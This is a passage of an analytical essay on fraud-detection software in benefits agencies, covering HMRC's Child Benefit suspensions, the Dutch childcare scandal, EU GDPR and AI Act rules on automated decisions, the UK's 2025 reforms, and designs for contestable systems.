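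All these numbers are invented, and they are based on the assumption that every review reaches the right answer, although real reviewers make mistakes. Twelve missed payments to one person count the same as one missed payment each for twelve people, though only the first is likely to end in eviction. The numbers also leave out the distress of a false accusation and the people who give up their claims. For the agency, they leave out any money it later recovers and the possibility that more people will attempt fraud if they know that payments continue during a review.

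### Child Benefit and the travel records

A real British case resembles the first policy. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who normally have to live in the UK. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, HMRC had the Home Office compare claimants' details with passenger records. This identified people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, immediately suspended the payments and wrote to the claimants asking for proof that they lived in the UK.

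The reason for such a flag can be stated in one sentence, which is that the records showed the claimant had left and not come back. But the records were often misleading, because they show who intended to travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic, across the land border, also seemed never to have returned.

The National Audit Office estimates that HMRC confirmed 38% of the cases as ineligible. HMRC either confirmed another 59% as eligible or dropped them after checking payroll records, so it should not have suspended payments to roughly 14,000 claimants. The 38% may include some eligible families, since HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply.

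Nobody can work out the person-weeks for these families, because HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment. HMRC had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. Its performance measures mostly tracked compliance results, such as the losses it prevented. Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, concluded in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* that HMRC had not struck the right balance between detecting fraud and managing the effects on claimants. Since March 2026, HMRC has given people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends a payment.

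### Whether proven reliability makes explanation unnecessary

The ethicist Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge medical AI by its accuracy. As Buijsman summarises it, medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, and people explain their own decisions imperfectly, so it makes little sense to hold software to a higher standard. If doctors choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients' diseases go undiagnosed.

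The benefits example largely supports London's argument. Suppose an opaque model wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest recipients instead of 5%. The agency would stop 98 honest people's payments, for a total loss of 1,176 person-weeks of payments, a fiftieth of the original figure. Insisting on a readable model with the 5% error rate would be hard to defend to the other 4,802 honest people whose payments it would stop. But each of the 98 would still lose 12 weeks' money, and might find it harder to persuade a caseworker who has hardly ever seen the software make a mistake.

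Buijsman's main reply is that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people often make the final decision. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without AI assistance and 53.9% with it, although the AI was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they mostly kept their own answer.

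This shows that accuracy is not enough, though not that explanations would have helped. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual kinds of explanation, such as feature attributions and counterfactuals, have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments. A few studies found improvements when researchers designed explanations to make the AI's answer easier to check. Buijsman also grants that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions despite these difficulties, there is no objection to it based on outcomes.

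A second reply concerns the word "proven". *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2024) points out that medicine has three advantages that other fields often lack: researchers can verify a treatment in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. A benefits agency and a recipient it suspects of fraud have conflicting interests. Predictions of fraud are easier to verify than some others, because investigators can establish what a recipient earned, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

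Even a good trial proves reliability only for the system tested. HMRC ran a pilot in 2024 and found 61% of the claimants it contacted to be ineligible, which it took as support for suspending payments immediately. Before the full launch, it moved a check of payroll records from the start of the process to the end, because temporary staff could not carry it out. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC discovered only after the launch. Because of these differences, the pilot was poor evidence about the system HMRC launched. On a comparable basis, the share of ineligible cases fell from 54% to 38%, though the auditors warn that the two stages are difficult to compare. HMRC attributes the fall to a later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone.

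### Whether legitimate decisions need explanations anyway

Lazar's deeper objection to judging systems by their accuracy is that governments and large companies use software to exercise power over people who have no comparable power over them. Those in power must decide well, in the right way, and with the authority to do so, which is why even a wise and kindly dictator is objectionable.

In Lazar's account, legitimate power stays within set limits and follows clear rules that people know in advance. People can see the reasons for an adverse decision and contest it, and those in power answer for what they do. Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether those in power meet these standards. For example, if a town secretly appointed 100 litter constables by computer and kept no record of the choice, a constable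 who ordered a passer-by to pick up rubbish would have no way to prove any authority. Lazar argues that the town would have failed to confer it.

For Lazar, the explanation should cover the rules the agency applied, the evidence it used, whether it treated similar people alike, and who authorised the decision. This requirement is in some ways less demanding than it sounds, because it does not include a technical account of how a neural network reaches its scores. The agency owes the explanation primarily to the political community, so explaining the whole system may be enough where individual stakes are modest. Buijsman thinks that people who want to challenge particular decisions need more than system-wide information, and draws on other philosophers who hold that people should have a say in decisions about themselves even when it would not change the result.

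Both arguments concern legitimacy, which the risk formula omits. An agency that stopped payments by secret rules would wrong its recipients even if it never made a mistake. But legitimacy does not lower the risk. If Parliament debated and published the policy of stopping payments for 12 weeks, honest recipients would still lose 58,800 person-weeks of payments. A system therefore has to pass separate tests of legitimacy and safety, and explanation contributes much more to the first.

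Buijsman suggests a way to use opaque software without leaving decisions unexplained. A health insurer's software scores claims and automatically pays those above a threshold. Employees assess the rest without AI assistance and pay a large share of them, so every refusal comes from a person who can give reasons for it. The benefits agency could similarly let the software clear some files and have caseworkers investigate the others without seeing a score.

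The arrangement would suit insurance claims better than fraud detection. The insurer tells its employees that the remaining claims are complicated, but a caseworker who receives a file from the fraud software knows that it looked suspicious, even if the screen hides the number. The caseworker also could not explain why the software had singled out this recipient, and an investigation can itself be a burden.

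### Whether the risk lies in the use

A third objection is that risk depends on what people use a system for and which values are at stake, rather than on the system's properties. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed grounds for this view. It examines the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, not the law the EU later adopted, but its main points apply to any attempt to measure risks to people's rights.

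They start from the premise that facts alone cannot determine what counts as a risk or how much of it is acceptable. In medicine, it is usually worse to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm, while in criminal law it is usually worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Software equally accurate in both settings could therefore be acceptable in one but not the other. Different measures of fairness also express different ideas of justice, so an engineer who selects one is making a political choice.

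Orwat and colleagues are also wary of quantification. A figure can look objective while concealing the judgments behind it, and people tend to ignore whatever nobody has quantified. A sliding scale may also suggest that violating a right by a few per cent is acceptable. They doubt that anyone can measure an injury to human dignity at all. They also object to leaving these judgments to standards bodies and companies, because neither has a democratic mandate and companies have a financial interest in the outcome.

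Most of these criticisms apply to the person-weeks calculation. It counts only the missed payment as harm, and it does not determine how many weeks of fraud are as bad as one week of undeserved hardship. However, it does show that an agency that stops payments immediately has in effect chosen a ratio above three. If the agency publishes the calculation, legislators and recipients can dispute that ratio more easily than if the agency only describes its policy as tough on fraud.

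However, a system's risk depends on more than its use. Schuett (2023) observes in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that systems with the same application can pose different risks, because much depends on the technique, and that no technique is risky in every application. All five policies in the earlier table are for fraud detection in one agency, yet the harm to honest recipients ranges from zero to 58,800 person-weeks. Schuett also cites a survey that separates a system's internal characteristics, such as interpretability, from the operator's ability to intervene and from the system's effect on its surroundings. The five properties help to determine how often each outcome happens and how long it lasts, while values determine how bad it is.

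### Conflicts between the properties

Improving one property can weaken another. The best-known conflict, between explainability and accuracy, may be the least serious. Buijsman cites several studies that looked for a clear trade-off between the two and found none.

A more reliable system can make people less attentive to its errors. Buijsman describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of an AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. At the benefits agency, such a loss of vigilance could cancel out an improvement in the software. If the agency halved its wrong flags, but the share that staff caught and undid in time fell from 60% to 20%, the risk to honest recipients would stay the same.

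Making errors quick to correct can conflict with making decisions accurate. HMRC sent claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions, because the pilot had shown that it needed more information to confirm eligibility. The extra questions may have made its decisions more accurate, but they also made it harder for eligible families to get their money back. When HMRC later accepted confirmation by telephone without documents, families could clear themselves more easily, but some people who had moved abroad perhaps could too.

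The hardest conflict is between consistent rules and overrides in individual cases. Lazar's standards require officials to treat like cases alike, and a rule that nobody can override always does this, even when the rule is wrong. Once caseworkers can override the software, the result depends partly on who reviews the case. Of the caseworkers described earlier, Anna has a 10% chance of lifting an honest recipient's flag and Priya has an 80% chance, and recipients cannot predict which of them will review their case.

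Some overrides are compatible with equal treatment. If Priya lifts Maria's flag because the postmarks show that two reports arrived on time, she is responding to a relevant difference that the software could not detect. Lifting it because Maria writes a good letter would be unfair to people who write badly. The agency could publish the grounds on which caseworkers may lift a flag and require them to record which one they used. A narrow list would make decisions more consistent but leave out some unusual cases, so when no listed ground applies, caseworkers would also need a way to pause a payment stop while someone more senior reviews the file.

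## What European and British law requires

In the European Union, two laws contain most of the relevant duties for automated decision systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, usually the deployer. The AI Act of 2024 divides its duties between the deployer and the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but has since rewritten the rule on automated decisions. It has no equivalent of the AI Act.

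| Property | Main provisions in EU law | Who bears the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | GDPR Articles 13 to 15; AI Act Articles 13 and 86 | The controller or deployer towards the decision subject; the provider towards the deployer |
| Reliability | GDPR Article 5; AI Act Articles 15 and 26 | The controller for the accuracy of personal data; the provider for the system; the deployer for monitoring it |
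| Intervenability | GDPR Article 22; AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | The controller for individual cases; the provider for the controls; the deployer for the staff who use them |
| Plausibility | No article of its own | Indirectly, the provider and the deployer |
| Predictability | No article of its own | Indirectly, the controller and the provider |

### When a decision is solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping Maria's payment certainly does. There are three exceptions:

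- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The agency has no contract with Maria, and she could hardly consent freely when she needs the money for rent. The agency can therefore let the software stop payments automatically only if a statute allows it.

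An automated decision still falls under Article 22 if a caseworker only clicks "confirm". European regulators require the person to have real influence over the outcome, and courts have looked at what reviewers actually do. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the flags, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found this review little more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as solely automated.

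In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU extended the rule to some organisations that only supply a score. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA which facts it had used and how it had weighted them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

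The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the law would leave a gap in people's protection, because the credit agency, which could explain the score, would have no duty to do so, and the lender, as the decision-maker, would usually be unable to. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

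The judgment matters for decision support because having a person involved at the end of the process may no longer be enough to avoid Article 22. The court did not establish how strongly that person must draw on a score for Article 22 to apply. Anna, the caseworker who confirms nearly every flag, probably draws strongly on her scores, while the child protection teams probably did not, since they could see a score but were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children. SCHUFA also concerned contracts between private parties, so a court would have to extend the judgment's reasoning to cover a company that sells fraud scores to a benefits agency.

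### Explainability

A controller that makes solely automated decisions must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for them. Articles 13 and 14 require it to do this without being asked, and Article 15 lets people request the information later.

Lawyers disagreed for years about how much detail this required. The Court of Justice settled much of the argument in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and the dispute over whether it had done so reached the Court.

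The Court held that the controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

Maria's counterfactual letter, about two late reports rather than four, is close to what the Court suggested. The words "actually applied" also amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness, which would rule out a convincing story about why people like Maria commit fraud. But the judgment does not settle which of several true counterfactuals the agency must send, so the agency could still choose the one about her earnings.

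In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, Douglas (2025) doubts that post hoc explanations of opaque models can meet such a standard and concludes that the law should limit full automation to models people can interpret. This is a good objection to feature attributions, but it is weaker against counterfactuals, which describe the model accurately, though incompletely.

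The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from the right of access in advance.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, including for decisions a person makes with a system's help. Someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision can require the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Maria's caseworker could not meet this requirement by repeating the score, because the caseworker's own judgment is part of the decision. The agency's policy of stopping payments before asking questions is arguably a main element too, though no court has yet ruled on this.

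The right applies only to high-risk systems on a list in the Act, and only where other EU law does not already provide it. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as examples of high-risk uses. The list also includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. It would probably cover the fraud software, because the software's flags stop payments. If the agency used the flags only to choose files for investigation, it would be less clear whether the list covered the software.

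Article 13 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires an explanation for the deployer. The provider must design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output, and must supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, performance and known risks. Article 13 does not give Maria a right to these instructions.

### Reliability

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must also state the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

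The Act sets no minimum accuracy. The provider of the fraud software could report an accuracy of 94.7%, even though three-quarters of the software's flags are wrong. A regulator could object that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for rare events like fraud, but would have to justify that objection.

Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for the input data it controls, so the agency, not the vendor, would be responsible for the mailroom's misleading dates. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate, and Maria can use it to have the dates in her file corrected. That correction does not by itself oblige the agency to recalculate other people's old flags.

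The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Article 15 would therefore probably not apply to a scheme like Robodebt, which raised false debts by averaging income with a fixed formula, and it might not apply to a points table drawn up by officials. The GDPR would still apply to both because it covers the use of personal data, whatever the technique.

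### Intervenability

When a controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22 also gives the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When the controller relies on a statute, the statute itself must contain the safeguards. Maria's right to human review would therefore depend largely on how well her national parliament had drafted the law.

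It might also come too late. The GDPR gives a controller one month to respond to such a request, and allows two more for complex or numerous requests. In the earlier timetable, Maria's rent was due two weeks after the flag. An agency could meet the legal deadline and still leave her in arrears, unless national law required it to keep paying her in the meantime.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

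These two articles deal with several of the failures in the Polish job centres, but they don't limit how often reviewers may err. The Act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't require the deployer to test it on settled cases, so Green's demand for evidence before adoption goes further than the law.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to connecting intervention with the risk to people. Before using most listed high-risk systems, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the systems' impact on fundamental rights. Banks that score credit and insurers that price life or health cover have the same duty. The assessment must describe how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must report the results to the market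 surveillance authority.

This would give the benefits agency a natural place to publish the person-weeks calculation, although Article 27 does not require the agency to make one or to publish the full assessment. It also does not set a level of risk at which the agency must abandon its plan. The GDPR already requires controllers to assess high-risk uses of personal data, and the new assessment can build on the GDPR assessment.

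### Plausibility and predictability without an article

Plausibility appears mainly in Article 14. The people overseeing a system must be able to spot anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret outputs correctly and remain aware of automation bias. This assumes they know enough to notice when an output is odd. However, the Act does not require outputs to make sense to an expert, and such a rule would be unwise because it would count against the AI agent that corrected the physicists.

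The law supports predictability more broadly but less strongly. The instructions that Article 13 of the AI Act requires for deployers must cover the circumstances in which a system is likely to create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Staff at the benefits agency could use this information to check flags on casual workers more closely. The GDPR's duty to explain likely consequences in advance helps decision subjects a little. Neither law guarantees that Maria can calculate her result beforehand, or that advice about two late reports will still hold after the system is next retrained.

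Human rights law can fill some of these gaps. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined records from several agencies to select people for investigation, including for benefit fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It objected that people could not find out how the risk model worked or check its results. Such a ruling protects people against secret rules more than against unstable ones, and it requires somebody to bring a case.

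### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most of the listed uses, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The regulation, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to SCL, was the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission presented as simplifying the EU's digital laws. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the fraud software, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

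The right to an explanation in Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains most of these duties. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a person who invoked it now would probably face the objection that the rules for classifying systems do not apply yet. For now, someone in Maria's position has to rely on the GDPR, human rights law and her country's administrative law.

### The dispute over Article 22

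The other part of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would change the GDPR. It would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under the three existing exceptions. It would also allow a decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

The Commission's reason was legal certainty. On a strict reading, a lender could rely on the contract exception only if no person could assess the loan application. Since a person nearly always could, the exception would almost never apply, and a lender that wanted to automate its decisions would need explicit consent from each applicant. Barczentewicz, whose research centre supported much of the package, calls the Commission's clarification the most useful one in the proposed article. The Commission's accompanying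 text would also have directed controllers to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objects that the rewrite moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and AK Europa (2026), the Austrian Chamber of Labour's Brussels office, sees it as abandoning a general ban. This part of the criticism seems overstated, because a decision allowed "only" under three exceptions remains forbidden otherwise. The new wording might still encourage courts to read the exceptions more broadly, since the Court of Justice based its strict interpretation on the current text.

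The objection to the contract clause is stronger. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* warns that the clause could make it easier for companies to justify automated decisions in contractual settings. A lender or employer usually writes the contract, and if automation can count as "necessary" even when staff could make the decision, the word may come to mean little more than "cheaper". Supporters can reply that people would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result. How well those rights protect people depends on the quality of the review. The Commission carried out no impact assessment that might have estimated how many more decisions companies would automate.

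The change would make little difference to Maria, because the agency cannot rely on a contract with her. It would matter much more to borrowers, tenants and job applicants.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has rejected the Commission's structure but accepted much of its point about contracts. A first draft in February 2026 dropped the amendment. In April the Council's presidency restored it in a different form, which the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes as preserving the prohibition with limited exceptions. Article 22 would keep the "right not to be subject" and the three exceptions as they are. The clarification about contracts would move to recital 38 in the preamble, which guides interpretation but does not bind as an article does.

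The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), takes the same approach. The governments agreed their final position on 21 October. Summaries of that position by SCL and by White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, report no new approach to automated decisions. This suggests that the June compromise survived, but it is not certain because other parts of the text changed over the summer. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the October version includes an article on using personal data for AI, which the spring drafts had removed.

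Under the compromise, the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, would issue guidelines on the criteria for decisions based on profiling. Barczentewicz complains that this leaves too much to the Board, but the current GDPR already gives it nearly the same task, so this change is smaller than he suggests.

A separate amendment could affect explanations more than the rewrite of Article 22 would. The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse requests for access to data when people abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. A study for the European Trade Union Institute, which *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes, applied the proposed changes to four past cases. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to obtain information about how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them. The study concluded that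 workers in their position might first have to challenge a refusal, because the company could say they were only gathering evidence for a dispute. The Council's June draft is narrower and requires the controller to demonstrate abusive intent, but a company could still use the clause to delay access.

Members of the European Parliament tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb. On 24 November 2026, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations were still waiting for Parliament to adopt a position. The present Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree on a text.

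### The British rule

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. For most solely automated decisions, organisations no longer need one of three exceptions. They can use almost any ordinary legal ground for processing personal data, including their own legitimate interests, as long as they provide safeguards.

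| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Forbidden unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows it | Allowed with safeguards |
| Meaning of "solely" automated | Developed by courts and regulators | No meaningful human involvement, defined in the Act |
| Sensitive data, such as health records | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Still restricted, on similar grounds |
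| Safeguards | Listed in Article 22 for contracts and consent; left to the authorising law otherwise | The same list for all significant solely automated decisions |

A British employer can now use software to reject job applicants without their consent and without showing that automation is necessary. The employer must tell applicants about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. This places more of the burden on applicants, who have to respond after the rejection, when the post may already be filled.

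The British text, however, is clearer than the European one in two respects. It puts the test of meaningful human involvement into the statute, and it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision. A caseworker who confirms every flag would struggle to pass that test. But British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, so a company that only supplies scores may be able to argue that it makes no decision.

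The safeguards also cover decisions based on a statute, whereas the EU rule leaves the details to that statute. If the benefits agency were British, it could let the software stop Maria's payment under its ordinary public powers, and she would have a direct right to a human review. If the software used her health records, the agency would have to meet the stricter conditions for sensitive data. The Act does not require the agency to keep paying her while she waits for the review. Ministers can change some of these rules by regulation, for example by specifying what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the protection could become stronger or weaker without a new Act of Parliament.

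## Requirements that institutions must meet

One way to sort requirements is to ask whether a perfect change to the software could satisfy them if nothing else changed. Giving identical files identical scores depends on the software alone, but obliging the agency to keep paying Maria while she waits for a review takes a policy, a budget and perhaps a statute.

"Nothing else" includes the agency's records, staff, policies and legal powers. A developer could make the software write flawless explanations, but Maria's will arrive too late if the agency mails it only after stopping her payments. A model that processed its data without error would still flag her wrongly, because that data includes the mailroom's dates.

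All five properties turn out to have a technical part and an institutional part:

| Property | What better software can do | What the institution must do |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Give faithful reasons for each score | Send the reasons before the payment stops, and account for the threshold and the penalty |
| Plausibility | Show reviewers the reasons next to the documents behind them | Employ reviewers who know the subject and how the records come about |
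| Reliability | Make fewer errors on the data it receives | Correct the records, investigate random samples and decide how bad each kind of error is |
| Predictability | Attach well-calibrated confidence scores, and keep promised constraints after retraining | Publish the rules, announce changes and honour earlier advice |
| Intervenability | Let staff pause, change and reverse decisions, and log what they did | Give people the time, authority and appeal routes to do so |

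The requirements in the two columns can complement each other, but someone has to make a rule before a developer can implement it. For example, if parliament decides that payments continue during an appeal, a developer can build that rule into the payment system so that no clerk forgets to apply it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2013 the Netherlands began using a predictive algorithm to detect welfare fraud. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The tax authority treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years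 in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020).

A risk score can only pick people out. What happened to them next depended on three practices that a parliamentary inquiry examined in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020):

- "All or nothing" meant that a parent who made an error could lose the whole allowance, not just the part that the error affected.
- Under the "80/20" approach, officials acted against groups of parents and accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding ones, who had no means of redress.
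- Parents whom officials accused of "malice/gross negligence" could not arrange a payment plan.

Suppose a parent receives €9,000 in a year and pays €300 less than her share of the childcare costs. A proportionate rule might require her to repay €300. Under the "all or nothing" rule, she must repay the full €9,000, and if an official decides that she was grossly negligent, she cannot spread the debt over five years at €150 a month. A perfect model would also have flagged this parent, because she did underpay.

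She would also have had little chance of getting the demand reduced. The law contained no hardship clause, so it gave officials hardly any room to consider an honest mistake. NL Times reports that parents lost the allowance without receiving reasons, so they had to guess what to contest. Until October 2019, in the committee's view, the administrative courts applied the rules even more ruthlessly than the law required.

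Officials at the social affairs ministry had warned as early as August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. Four years later the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families, but the government regarded their case as isolated. The committee blames political pressure to fight fraud, the wish to process the allowance cheaply in bulk, and ministries that each left the problem to another. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) summarises the still broader verdict of a later inquiry, which found that cabinet and parliament had failed, the agencies had acted unlawfully and the judiciary had offered no protection.

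It is unclear how many of the accusations began with a score. The 2020 committee's remit excluded blacklists and the risk profiles that used nationality. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) dates the harsh repayments from 2004, before the algorithm was introduced. The rules could therefore ruin people without the algorithm, though it probably affected which people were ruined.

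### Designing a system that people can contest

The parents needed someone who would listen to their arguments and had the power to act on them. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed research from 2016 to 2021 on how to provide this, and combined the proposals into a framework. It has five features:

1. Built-in safeguards limit what the software can do alone. For example, a second system outside the organisation could check each decision and send disagreements to a person.
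2. Interactive controls let staff, and sometimes decision subjects, correct a decision or add missing context.
3. Explanations cover the organisation's rules as well as the model, and justify the decision.
4. Review channels let people, or others acting for them, question a decision and exchange arguments with someone who can change it.
5. Tools for scrutiny give outsiders documentation and performance figures for the whole system.

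The framework adds six practices for the organisation. The organisation should assess possible harms before building the system, and let the people affected debate the choice of data and model. It should then test the system during development, monitor it after launch, teach users its limits and open it to outside oversight.

The emphasis on exchanging arguments rules out some of what agencies call appeals. If Maria objects and a clerk merely runs her file through the software again, nobody has answered her. Alfrink and colleagues also want reviewers to have more information than the software gave them. But even a well-informed reviewer cannot relax a rule that the law makes absolute. In workshops with 60 people in four countries, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, found that participants saw AI as applying rigid criteria. It seemed to them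 to lack what the researchers call "negotiability", the ability to go beyond formal criteria. Human officials can lack it too, as the Dutch officials did.

Alfrink and colleagues offer the framework as a starting point for testing, so there is not yet evidence that its proposals work. Yurrita Semperena (2025) provides some evidence in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*. In her online experiment, explanations and appeal mechanisms made people regard a decision process as fairer. That is encouraging, but an agency could make its appeals seem fairer without correcting any more errors.

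### Complaining together

Appeals put the work of challenging a decision on the person who has just lost money because of it. Yurrita Semperena interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and concluded that contesting a decision is cooperative work, and that people's ability to do it depends on officials, advisers and others around them.

Alfrink and colleagues therefore recommend allowing third parties to represent people and groups to contest decisions together. Suppose the mailroom's delays caused 300 wrong flags. If they appealed separately, all 300 recipients would have to find an old envelope, but a welfare association acting for all of them could demand the mailroom's log once. Publishing appeal outcomes would help people discover that others have the same problem.

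Representatives, however, have interests of their own. They may prefer cases that attract publicity, or accept a low settlement for people they have never met. An independent party should check that a settlement is fair, and each recipient should be free to pursue her own case.

### Who has to prove an error

When the evidence is missing, whoever has the burden of proof loses. Suppose the records needed to settle a case are missing for 40% of the people the agency flags, and that this rate is the same for honest and dishonest recipients. If recipients have to prove their innocence, 1,960 of the 4,900 honest ones will fail. If the agency has to prove fraud, 640 of the 1,600 people who committed it will keep their money.

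Robodebt put this burden on recipients. Putting all of it on the agency would also be a problem, because the recipient may be the only one who knows about wages she received in cash. A sensible division would make each side produce what it can most easily obtain. The agency would supply postmarks and employers' payroll records, and Maria would supply her bank statements. If the agency had thrown away her envelopes, it could not hold the missing envelopes against her.

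### Appeals that suspend the consequence

Even when the burden of proof is correctly assigned, people may be unable to pay their rent if their payments stop before their case is heard. An appeal with suspensive effect keeps the payments going until a reviewer has decided. Maria would send a short objection in the first week of March, receive her payment on the 8th as usual, and dispute the postmarks afterwards. The earlier comparison of person-weeks suggests how much hardship this could prevent.

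People who know that they will lose can exploit the rule to gain a few more payments. The agency might make losers repay the money with a penalty, but honest recipients who are unsure of winning would then be afraid to appeal. A deadline for the agency is probably better. If nobody decides the appeal within six weeks, say, the flag lapses. This gives managers a reason to hire enough reviewers, but also a reason to reject appeals without reading them, so an independent body would have to check a sample of the rejections.

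### Liability and compensation

At present, a wrong flag may cost the agency nothing. If it had to pay £200 to every honest recipient whose payment it stopped, its 4,900 wrong flags would cost £980,000, and halving them would save it £490,000. But if only one wronged recipient in ten claimed the money, halving the errors would save £49,000. Compensation therefore changes an agency's incentives most when it is paid automatically.

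Liability can also make officials reluctant to admit mistakes. Fear of the financial and legal consequences was one explanation the Dutch committee heard for years of delay. Having a central government fund pay instead of the agency might reduce this fear, but it would also remove the agency's financial reason to make fewer errors.

Victims may wait a long time for redress in any case. In February 2024, three years after the government resigned, some parents told the press that they had still seen no change in their lives, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

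### Keeping the organisation in the loop

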